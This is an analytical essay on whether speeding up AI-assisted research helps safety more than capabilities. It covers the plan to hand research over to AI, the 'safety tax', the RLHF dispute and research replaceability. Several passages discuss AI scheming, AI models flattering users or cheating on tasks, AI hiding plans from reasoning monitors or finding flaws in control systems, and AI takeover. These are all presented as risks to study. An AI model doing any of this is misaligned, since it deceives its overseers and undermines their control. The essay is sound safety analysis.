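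Their main reason is that a weaker AI is less likely to be scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate. People can also check its work more easily, and it would have a harder time taking over. Using a weaker AI would add little delay. It might work 20 times as fast as people, compared with 500 times for a smarter AI, but people would need months to make the handover safe in either case. If they need three months and the AI then does research that would take people a year, the total is 3.6 months with the weaker AI and 3.0 with the smarter one.

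The first AIs in charge wouldn't have to be perfect, because if they were aligned and wise enough, they would make their successors wiser and better aligned, and small faults would shrink with each generation. Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like this can happen, but don't know how good the first AIs would have to be. They suggest aiming for the judgement of top human safety researchers. They think Shah, Kokotajlo, Soares or Anthropic's Jared Kaplan would probably be good enough, even though the four disagree a lot.

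A reconstruction of the argument on LessWrong gives the example of a careful company whose reckless rival is three months from an intelligence explosion. Dealing with this safely might require discoveries that would take human researchers 25 to 125 years. To make them in three months, AIs would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as those researchers.

The reconstruction reaches that result by multiplying three advantages. The AIs might think 50 times as fast as people. Replacing 1,000 people with 100,000 AIs might add a factor of only 10 to 20, because output grows more slowly than the number of researchers. Working around the clock adds a factor of about three. The combined factor is 1,500 to 3,000, at least three times the most the company would need.

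That margin is smaller for serial work. AIs that thought 50 times as fast as humans and worked around the clock would get through it 150 times as fast, so one of the 25-year chains in Soares's model would take them two months. If they thought only 30 times as fast, the chain would take 3.3 months, which is too late.

Human checking would slow everything down much more. The reconstruction's guess is that people who checked all the important work might speed research up tenfold, but not a hundredfold. At the tenfold rate, three months would yield two and a half years of research, a tenth of the lowest estimate of what the company needs. To do enough in that time, the company would have to let the AIs work largely unchecked, which would be disastrous if they were scheming.

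Better conceptual reasoning could allow an earlier handover. Suppose a company's AI writes excellent code but has poor judgement. The company could train a larger model with good enough judgement, but this would use up some of its lead and might make scheming more likely. If somebody had already found a way to improve judgement directly, the company could use the smaller model and spend the time it saved on testing.

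This benefit depends on how the company behaves. A company that hands over on a fixed date, however good its AI is, won't use a smaller model just because the AI's judgement has improved. If it never hands over, it will still be limited by how fast people can check the work. In both cases, better reasoning might also make the AI better at scheming. Executives or politicians could also use an AI with excellent strategic judgement to seize power, and they might be able to switch off any safeguards meant to stop them.

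Greenblatt and Stastny describe this plan as probably the best option for a company that can't slow down, but they don't recommend it over having more time, and they say that deferring in a rush would pose huge risks. They leave the prevention of scheming mostly to other work. They also worry that an AI may need to learn from limited experience as efficiently as the best human experts before anyone can rely on its judgement. Such an AI could become vastly superhuman by training on more experience than any person gets in a lifetime, so there might be no safe moment to hand over.

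### AI that advises a pause

Wei Dai's earlier plan was to make AI better at philosophy, so that aligned AIs could help people align the next ones. He came to think this might be too hard. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (Dai, 2026) suggests improving AI's strategic judgement instead. Feedback on high-level strategy is rare, as it is in philosophy, but good strategy is easier to define, and AI could build on simpler kinds of strategy that are easier to teach. An AI that was good enough at strategy might conclude that recursive self-improvement was too dangerous for now and help people arrange a worldwide pause.

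Dai prefers this to an AI that refuses to do capabilities research, because a company could train the refusal away. But one commenter thought a company might also train an AI to underestimate the risks. Another observed that many people already understand why building superintelligence now is a bad idea and lack only the power to coordinate the world. The proposal is therefore more useful if AI can help rivals find an agreement they would keep than if it can only tell them they need one. Dai adds that better strategy could help a misaligned AI take over.

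### The safety tax and its peak

Cotton-Barratt uses the term "safety tax" for the amount that people must invest in safety to stay safe as a technology becomes more powerful. With most technologies, the tax depends on what there is to discover. AI is unusual because it can change how well people do research and coordinate, so the tax also depends on which tasks AI learns to help with first.

Suppose a company needs one unit of safety progress for every four units of capability progress, and a unit of each costs the same. Then it has to spend 20% of its research budget on safety. If AI makes capabilities research ten times as productive but does nothing for safety research, the share rises to 71%. If AI makes safety research ten times as productive first, the share falls to about 2%. A company in a race might tolerate spending 20% on safety, but few would spend 71% while their rivals spent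 nothing.

Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. An AI about as clever as a person would find it hard to build an independent base of power or run a secret research laboratory, so the danger to humanity's survival is still limited. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier systems should have worked out much of the theory of alignment. In between, AI is powerful enough to be very dangerous but may be superhuman at only some kinds of research. It may well become superhuman at capabilities research first, because good measures of success are easier to design for it.

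Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in this picture, and the later fall in the tax depends on AI becoming good at philosophical questions. One commenter considered a superintelligence that was trying to do what people wanted but that nobody had made a special effort to teach philosophy. The commenter gave only a 30–40% chance that it would be competent enough to avoid causing a catastrophe through bad philosophy. If that is right, the tax could stay high well beyond Cotton-Barratt's peak.

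Greenblatt and Stastny describe a similar tax, also measured in time, which is the lead that AIs would need over outside threats to keep their successors safe. They think the necessary work could take negligible effort or ten times as much as improving capabilities. They still give the AIs a better than 90% chance of managing with a lead of about a month, provided the first handover goes well. The AIs could gain more time by negotiating with rivals or sharing their safety methods.

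### Which research will AI speed up first?

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (January 2026) forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research. To make the forecast, it scores ten research areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as task length, the need for original insight and the amount of data. A higher score means that AI should speed up the area sooner. The table shows the two most heavily weighted factors and the overall result.

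| Area of research | Clear feedback | Not limited by computing power | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment theory | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Overseeing AI smarter than the overseer | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Understanding models' internal workings | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Controlling AI that may be scheming | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Better pretraining algorithms | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
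| Better training after pretraining | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Producing and selecting data | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| More efficient training and use | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Software that turns models into agents | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |

The top five safety areas average 5.21, while the five capability areas average 6.45. Safety research has the advantage of needing less computing power, because an extra thousand AI researchers can accomplish little if all their experiments need the same scarce chips. But capabilities research has much clearer feedback, needs less original insight and attracts more money from companies. A scheming AI would also have less reason to sabotage capabilities research.

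The result holds under fairly large changes to the weights. The weight on the advantage in computing power would have to more than double to make the two averages equal. Ignoring scheming narrows the gap but doesn't close it. To close the gap through feedback alone, safety research would need slightly better feedback than capabilities research has now.

The scores are much less certain. They combine one person's judgement after about a week's thought with ratings from three AI models, and the forecast's conclusions are meant to be taken lightly. It gives no dates and includes the caveat that better AI might speed up every area at nearly the same time. A commenter thought it underestimated a problem for capabilities research. When AIs can do tasks that take months, developers may have to wait months to find out whether a new AI is better, while many alignment questions might still need only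 short tasks.

Some ways of changing the order don't require a more capable model. A company could give each new model to its safety researchers for a month before using it to improve capabilities, or promise them a fixed share of its computing power. Outside researchers could turn vague safety problems into ones with measurable answers, prepare detailed plans for AIs to carry out, and publish records of failed experiments. The forecast most strongly favors building tools for automated safety research now, but warns that some of this work would also help capabilities research.

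### The case against speeding up these skills

A critic on LessWrong argued in 2026 that speeding up alignment-relevant capabilities is a bad bet, because the same weaknesses in AI hold back both safety and capabilities research. AI judges evidence poorly, struggles with messy concepts and is unreliable where nobody can check the answer. Fixing any of these weaknesses would also help it choose better capabilities experiments or invent new ways of training models. Like Conjecture, the critic gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which looked like a modest way to get more careful answers until companies began training models to use it. Even if a new technique made AI better only at philosophy, companies might adapt it to other skills.

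Earlier superintelligence would also leave less time for plans that AI can't speed up much, such as campaigning for a pause, raising money for a new line of research and developing ways to verify how countries use their chips. One reader answered that better AI researchers would do more safety work before it was too late. The critic doubted that AI that was six months more advanced would help people much in getting a bill through Congress, but thought it would help companies a lot.

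The critic also doubted that such an AI could be trusted. Developers still can't reliably stop models from flattering users or breaking their own guidelines. An AI could be brilliant at alignment research and still tell its developers what they want to hear, and they might not notice because the work is hard to check. The critic expected general progress to improve research ability but not trustworthiness. That lack of trustworthiness makes *w* small in the formula. If nobody can use the AI's research safely, *w* is zero and the project only uses up time.

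Some supporters say that they can't speed up capabilities much anyway, because companies have already spent billions of dollars on them. The critic thought it was hard to hold three beliefs at once:

- outsiders can easily improve the skills needed for alignment;
- those skills overlap with the ones needed for capabilities research;
- companies have already found all the easy improvements in capabilities.

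If outsiders can still find easy improvements in a skill that overlaps with capabilities research, then companies have missed some that matter for capabilities.

### Philosophy and the Ainu language

A researcher who builds philosophy datasets for language models replied that all three beliefs can be true. Suppose a speaker of Ainu, an indigenous language of Japan with very few living speakers, wants a model to hold ethical debates in Ainu. Debating ethics in Ainu overlaps heavily with debating ethics in English, and companies have already put enormous effort into English. The speaker could still improve the model's Ainu a great deal without making it any better at debating in English.

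The example works because the skill has two parts, and the easy improvements are in the part companies have neglected. Philosophy might be similar, since a model may already reason well but fail to do so on unfamiliar subjects. While working on a decision-theory dataset, the researcher saw older Claude models justify a choice by saying that 0 is greater than 1, a mistake the researcher didn't remember them making elsewhere. A few examples could teach a model to use the arithmetic it already knows when it thinks about decision theory, without making it better at arithmetic.

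This shows that the three beliefs are compatible, but not that philosophy is like Ainu. To help with safety, what a model learns from philosophy also has to carry over to conceptual questions about alignment, and it has to carry over much less to designing new AI systems.

The researcher gave two reasons to expect this. Capabilities researchers had often told the researcher that a philosophy dataset was too far from the tasks customers care about to help much, since training on one kind of task usually doesn't improve distant ones at small scale. Developers also have a better way to train originality in maths and AI research, where they can generate a billion attempts at a problem, check them automatically and reward the one with a brilliant new solution. In philosophy, nobody could reliably pick out that attempt, so the training would probably reward nonsense. A company that wanted more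 inventive AI researchers would therefore have little reason to train them on philosophy.

On this view, projects that add to a model's knowledge of one field, such as recording philosophers' discussions or writing good test questions, are safer than developing new general training methods, which could improve a model at almost anything. The researcher advised against working on such methods, mainly because companies would probably find the useful ones themselves.

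On trust, the researcher argued that today's models are already aligned enough that better skills make them more useful. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is much more helpful with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1. This is a good answer for work that people still check, but a much weaker one for a full handover, in which hundreds of thousands of AIs might work for months on questions that people can't check.

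### Could better reasoning make AI less safe?

The dataset researcher worried less about general capabilities than about skills that could help AI take over and that companies aren't trying to improve. It might be easy, for instance, to make a model much better at finding flaws in the systems meant to control it. Because nobody else is working hard on such a skill, one project could make a large difference.

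williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, goes further and argues that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what keeps current AIs safe. On this account, today's models are already somewhat misaligned, but they don't think about their goals coherently enough to act on them as a plan. A model might cheat on one task and flatter a user on another without ever working out what it wants overall. Better reasoning could help it do so, and it would then become less useful for the narrower safety tasks that people can give it now.

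The proposal's supporters accept part of this. In a passage that williawa quotes, they call the risk of more scheming "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines". But they expect better reasoning to speed up safety research more than scheming. One argument is that scheming also requires other skills, such as hiding plans from anyone who reads the model's written reasoning. The disagreement is partly about what current misalignment is like. Better reasoning should help a model that basically wants to do what people intend, but it would endanger people if it led a model to notice that its aims conflict with theirs.

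### An experiment that could settle it

The critic said they would change their mind if they saw successful examples of improving a narrow skill with a method that doesn't work just as well for other skills. Researchers could look for such an example by comparing three copies of the same model. They would train the first on a philosophy dataset and the second on an equal amount of mathematics and code, and give the third no extra training. They would then test all three on new conceptual questions about alignment, on AI research tasks, and on skills such as finding flaws in control systems.

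Cooper and colleagues have built much of what the first test would need. Their index combines three benchmarks. The first compares models' ratings of philosophical and strategic arguments with experts' ratings. The second checks whether models' beliefs are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't think two events together are more likely than one of them alone. The third has 407 decision theory questions, most written by Caspar Oesterheld of Redwood Research, about situations such as dealing with a near copy of oneself. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of an estimated maximum of about 91.

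The existing scores can support either side. Claude Fable 5 beat Anthropic's other models on many outside tests but not on this index, which suggests that conceptual reasoning is partly separate from general ability. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* raises the possibility that training for maths and code damages philosophical ability. But scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024 as companies released better general models, so the two can't be completely separate. These models differ in too many ways to show what a philosophy dataset alone would do.

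Researchers could use the experiment to estimate *a* and *b* by comparing each improvement with the normal rate of progress on the same test. Suppose philosophy training improved conceptual alignment work as much as six months of ordinary progress, and AI research as much as one month. Then *a* would be roughly six months and *b* roughly one month. If *h* is again half of *w*, the project would be worth four and a half months of AI help. If the training improved AI research by five months instead, the project would do as much harm as losing one and a half months of that help.

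The researchers could also test trust by adapting the method that Højmark's team used on o3, giving each copy documents describing a grader that prefers a pleasing but false conclusion to an honest one. If the philosophy-trained copy found more errors in alignment research and reported them whatever the grader preferred, the case for giving it more work would be stronger. If it found more errors but hid them when the grader preferred good news, williawa's fear would look justified. The researchers would need to repeat all of this with models of several sizes, because a dataset that teaches a small model only philosophy might teach a much larger one how to do research in general.

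## Does the work count if others would have done it?

A philosophy dataset that saves alignment researchers six months is worth much less if a company was about to make the same one. A dangerous discovery does less damage if rivals were only weeks away from it. The formula for a project's value accounts for this by subtracting the chance of a good outcome without the project. Defenders of capabilities research often say that somebody else would have done it anyway, which is a better excuse the sooner that would have happened.

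### How far can one discovery move the date?

Suppose a team finds a better training method three months before its rivals would have. The team's work can bring superintelligence forward by at most three months, provided the rivals' version would have had the same consequences. The effect is smaller if something else, such as the supply of chips, is holding progress back.

There are roughly three possibilities:

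- Rivals are about to publish the same result, so the project has almost no effect, good or bad.
- Rivals would get there in a few months, so the project moves the date slightly.
- Nobody else is pursuing the idea, perhaps because most researchers expect it to fail. The project could then bring superintelligence years closer, or lead to a kind of AI that nobody would otherwise have built.

A team seldom knows which of these is true. Suppose it sees a 70% chance that rivals are one month behind, a 25% chance that they are six months behind, and a 5% chance that nobody else would make the discovery for five years. Without the team's work, the discovery would come an average of 0.7 × 1 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.05 × 60 = 5.2 months later, and more than half of that delay comes from the 5% chance. The team can be right that somebody else would probably have made the discovery soon and still badly underestimate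 the expected effect of its work.

### A safety method that improved the product

The best-documented dispute of this kind is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which alignment researchers developed and OpenAI later used in ChatGPT. It addresses the problem that many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people compared pairs of short clips of a system playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and the system learned to do more of what they preferred. People gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it complex new behaviours.

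Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions, perhaps with help from other AIs, and train it to act in ways they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't judge every consequence and an AI might behave well until it could seize power. But most of the researchers he talked to before 2017 thought human feedback was too expensive to use, so they weren't interested in these deeper problems. He worked on RLHF to show that it was practical and to prepare for more ambitious methods, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge.

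An early attempt with language models in 2017 looked unpromising, but an OpenAI team completed its first such project in 2019. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then applied the method to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. They used three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
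2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of many requests. The researchers trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The first model answered more requests, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from what it had learned in the first step, since it might otherwise find answers that scored well without being good.

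The reward model gives each answer a score, *r*. It learns scores that fit the contractors' choices according to the formula

P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a one-point lead means 73%, and a three-point lead means 95%. Ranking nine answers produces 36 of these comparisons, so the researchers got a lot of training data from each request.

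Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often in tasks such as summarising a text. Training it with RLHF took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

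Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than building larger models. This gave companies a commercial reason to work on alignment. It also made RLHF a capability advance, because customers could get more useful work from a much smaller model.

### Was it important to the business?

In 2023 Christiano defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) against the charge that it had sped up dangerous progress. He said that RLHF had so far had little effect on companies' revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He argued that as RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that others would develop it. Alignment researchers needed it early, in his view, because their more advanced methods use the same components, and because few people would worry about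 its subtle failures before anyone had built it. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, with slower progress at first and more abrupt progress later.

He compared holding back RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code so that people would hate taxes more. He guessed that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, including early work on language models, had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

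InstructGPT tests the claim about imitation by comparing its full method with the first step, imitation, alone. Its famous comparison between the small model and the large one doesn't settle the claim, because the large one had no training in following instructions. At 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred the full method to imitation alone about 73% of the time. If preferences add up as the reward formula assumes, reinforcement learning accounted for nearly three-fifths of the total improvement over GPT-3. Imitation was a useful substitute, but "nearly as well" seems too generous.

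Habryka thought the commercial value of RLHF lay mainly in preventing bad answers, which had ruined earlier chatbots. Average ratings can miss this, because a company may care most about how its chatbot responds when thousands of users try to make it say something outrageous. He pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023, which was hostile to some users. One commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka concluded that RLHF could determine whether a product was viable.

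Christiano replied that Microsoft had probably trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models trained without RLHF did not. Sydney is weak evidence, because nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it. The results for InstructGPT don't clearly support Habryka either. In a test of toxic language, the model trained only by imitation was the least toxic, although contractors liked its answers least.

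### Ten billion dollars, or a few weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Habryka guessed that it had caused the equivalent of about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF, which he considered the only big difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

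Christiano thought other differences mattered more. The underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and anyone could use it easily. People were also surprised because they hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He expected much the same reaction if OpenAI had instead trained ChatGPT to imitate good conversations. One commenter disagreed, having tested an earlier model's dialogue and found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out. That comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from other improvements to the model.

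Habryka reached his figure by estimating that the world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023, including spending inside large companies. He guessed that this total could easily vary by half from year to year and that successful products accounted for about half of the variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT would have to make up 8–20% of that amount to be worth $10 billion.

Christiano had objected that if one product affected AI investment so much, all the causes together would produce far more variation than there was. He later pointed out that this objection was flawed, because when causes are independent, the squares of their effects add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each could produce that variation, since 100 × 10² = 100². After learning how broadly Habryka was defining investment,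 Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have increased it by 2–5%.

They still disagreed about how much the money sped up AI. Christiano estimated that, without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building general AI and was worried about the race. If RLHF was responsible for half of the speedup Habryka estimated, it brought powerful AI four to eight weeks closer. In the version of Soares's model where each lost month lowers the chance of a good outcome by about 0.2 percentage points, that lowers the chance by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points.

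Christiano also thought that people would soon have realised how good the models were, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If it would have had the same effect on investors, releasing ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most those 15 weeks, even if ChatGPT caused the whole boom. But this doesn't show what would have happened without RLHF, because OpenAI used RLHF to train GPT-4 too.

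### If the method was inevitable, so were its benefits

Christiano was sure somebody would have applied RLHF to language models. He believed John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka answered that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might not have done the work if alignment researchers had warned that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. No company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, where many of the same people had gone.

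Other researchers were already working on the same commercial problem. By 2021 two groups had built large collections of tasks, called FLAN and T0, for training models to follow instructions. Nearly four times out of five, contractors preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 trained on these collections, so the substitutes were worse. But their existence suggests that companies would have kept looking for a better method, and they could have found one without Christiano's 2017 paper.

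Habryka also complained that supporters of RLHF had earlier justified the work by saying it probably wouldn't happen without them. They can't take credit for the benefits on those grounds and then excuse the harm by saying others would have done it anyway. A commenter made a similar objection to Christiano's defence. If others would have developed RLHF without any interest in alignment, they would also have produced its safety benefits, so the work achieved nothing. If they wouldn't have, the work was responsible for speeding up capabilities.

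Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or in a different way, can matter a great deal, and that one has to compare the size of the good and bad effects. This answers the claim that his work achieved nothing, but it also means that inevitability isn't much of a defence. Suppose a project brings a safety benefit forward by *s* months and a capability gain forward by *c* months. If each month of the benefit is worth *B* and each month of the gain does harm *H*, then

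value = *sB* − *cH*

If others would have produced the safety benefit and the capability gain at the same later date, *s* equals *c*. A shorter delay then makes the total smaller but can't turn harm into benefit. Replaceability can make an otherwise harmful project beneficial only if others would take longer to replace its safety benefit than its capability gain.

Christiano argued that alignment researchers had RLHF working years before it mattered commercially, while companies would have developed it only when they needed it. In his view, the researchers could therefore gain years of experience with a much smaller effect on when companies adopted it.

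But researchers couldn't do as much with those years as Christiano had hoped, because most of the methods meant to build on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3. He had expected debate and similar techniques to show interesting results with a fairly small version of that model, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100. He found this the most convincing argument that the work had little impact, since researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and studied something else in the meantime.

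Christiano's defence is therefore weaker than it looked in 2017, when the head start seemed more useful. Habryka has the better evidence that RLHF improved products, but he hasn't shown that companies would have gone without it for long. If they would have started using it only a few months later, both the harm and the benefit were modest, and the evidence doesn't show which was larger. Christiano thought the case against RLHF was weaker than the case against safety-minded people having helped train language models at all.

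### When everybody has the same excuse

Conjecture criticised Christiano's defence partly by arguing that others might not have acted soon. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier and commercial pressure was low, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them might have gone unused for a long time. Conjecture also warned that small accelerations would soon add up if every alignment researcher excused theirs this way.

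Suppose ten teams are working on the same dangerous method and would finish one month apart, and an eleventh would finish three years after the tenth. If the leading team stops, the method arrives a month later. If any one of the others stops instead, the date doesn't change. Each team can truthfully say that its own work makes little difference, but if all ten stop, the method arrives nearly four years later.

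A researcher who can't influence the other teams should count the month, while a professional body that sets rules for all ten should count the years. Researchers who publicly defend their own work fall in between, because others may copy their reasoning. A policy of abstaining is also more valuable if more people are likely to follow it.

Conjecture also argued that small accelerations compound, so an extra $2 billion of investment now becomes a much larger sum in a decade. Shah's reply about exponential growth applies here too. The time gained stays the same as the sum grows, unless the discovery also raises the rate of growth, for instance by starting a race.

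### Is safety work harder to replace?

In another LessWrong discussion, a writer argued that people who compare a project's effects on safety and capabilities often forget to consider whether others would have done the same work. The writer thought that most capability advances would soon happen anyway, while much safety research would not. A project can therefore widen the margin of safety even if it seems to help capabilities more.

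For example, suppose a project advances capabilities by three months and safety by one. If rivals would have made the same capability advance two weeks later, the project brings superintelligence forward by at most two weeks. If nobody else would have done the safety work for years, alignment is still a full month further ahead. The project therefore adds at least two weeks' worth of alignment progress by the time superintelligence arrives, although it looks harmful if we ignore what others would have done.

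The writer worried that without this correction, safety researchers would choose work that is harmless but useless. A serious solution to alignment might require them to imagine more powerful kinds of AI and understand intelligence more deeply, and both carry some risk.

This is a good argument for research that companies have little reason to fund, such as theoretical work on the goals of a superintelligence. It is much weaker for safety work that also improves a product. Once customers wanted chatbots that followed instructions, companies had a reason to develop RLHF or something like it, whatever they thought about superintelligence. Such work may still be worth doing, but others would have produced much of its safety benefit anyway, along with its commercial benefit.

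### When the replacement is an AI

By 2026, AI agents were doing much of the work at the leading companies, so if one company didn't make a discovery, a rival could make it without finding another team of people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people could produce about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

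Claude has also become good at finding improvements by itself. When Anthropic asked it to speed up the training code for a small model, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster the following April. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These gains depend on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't show how much faster Anthropic can train its real models. But they suggest that a rival with a similar AI could quickly find many ordinary improvements on its own.

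OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers use 3.1 "agent-workdays" for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means agents run for a combined 24.8 hours, often in parallel, for every eight hours a person works. The figure measures running time, not how much useful research the agents produce, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as more than three days of research output.

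OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the six months before the report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They still failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

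None of these figures directly shows how much faster AI itself is improving. METR (2026) warned in July that AI's contribution is hard to separate from people's, and that successes tend to be reported more than failures. Speeding up part of the work also has a limited effect on the whole. If AI could do 80% of a project instantly but people still had to do the other 20% at their old speed, the project would go only five times as fast.

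Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI progress differ widely. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that progress would double if AI made researchers work about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing, or about 40 times if that gain really was fourfold. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, and this fits Redwood's guess better.

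Faster research makes most individual discoveries easier to replace. If rivals work twice as fast, a three-month lead shrinks to six weeks. But if superintelligence is a year away, six weeks is about a ninth of the time left, whereas three months is only a fortieth if it is ten years away. An advance that makes AI better at research also speeds up later work, so six weeks of secret use by one company could have a larger effect than an ordinary advance would have in three months.

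Computing power can also move to other projects when one is restricted. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model after finding signs of dangerous hacking ability. The number of chips assigned to certain experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers shifted computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI's figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction therefore did little to reduce the amount of research, though it could still have reduced the danger if the other models were safer.

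People are harder to replace at choosing what to work on. High-level planning is still only a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents do. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 cases in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged that Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in a second set of cases, where the researcher had chosen well, Claude models suggested a better step only about 20% of the time.

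Anthropic argues that major new ideas are rare and that most progress comes from making a system larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at this kind of work. If Anthropic is right, someone who makes routine improvements to a leading model can increasingly say the work would have happened anyway, but someone who starts a new line of research can't be as confident of that.

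AI is also making some safety research easier to replace. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on how a weaker model could train a stronger one without holding it back. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Safety researchers who work on problems with a clear score may soon be as replaceable as capabilities researchers, while those who decide which problems matter will be harder to replace.

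## Can safety research increase the danger?

Alignment researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback to make AI safer, and companies then used it to make AI more useful. Other safety research could backfire in the same way, by making AI more capable and so bringing superintelligence closer. Even research that doesn't make AI more capable could backfire if developers respond to safer AI by taking bigger risks with it.

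### The balance between safety and capability

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capability that comes as a side effect of safety research. General capability here includes accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and making sequences of decisions. They think extra intelligence can help or harm safety, because a smarter model makes fewer careless mistakes but can do more damage if somebody misuses it or if it has the wrong goals.

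Capabilities research often serves safety goals. Pretraining makes models more accurate and harder to confuse with unusual inputs. An agent that understands the world better is less likely to cause side effects by accident. If it plans further ahead, it can achieve harder goals, but it may also take more care to avoid actions it can't undo.

Safety research can also raise capability. Training a model on users' preferences tends to make it smarter, because people prefer smart assistants. Truthfulness combines accuracy (having correct beliefs), calibration (being as confident as the evidence justifies) and honesty (reporting what one believes). Accuracy is an ordinary capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

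Under one proposed standard, researchers would have to show that a method improves safety more than capability, and preferably that it barely improves capability at all. They would measure its effect on a safety score and on a general one, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of images for models to classify. Anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike those a model has seen before, passes this test. More accurate models tend to be better at it, but researchers have also found ways to improve it without raising accuracy.

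Some researchers say they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that safety researchers already have plenty of neglected problems to study and can wait for others to build the better models. They are also unconvinced by teams that cite good motives as a reason to race ahead, because they doubt any team could reliably keep a large lead.

### A checklist for researchers

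Hendrycks and Mazeika turned this advice into a form that researchers can fill in about their own papers. Six of its fifteen questions concern the balance between safety and capability:

- How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities?
- How might it speed up general capabilities or the arrival of existential risks?
- Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on?
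- Does it help with general goals, such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or following clear instructions?
- Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict how good people are at the skill?
- Does it improve safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities?

The first two questions need written answers. The other four have boxes, and a tick is a warning.

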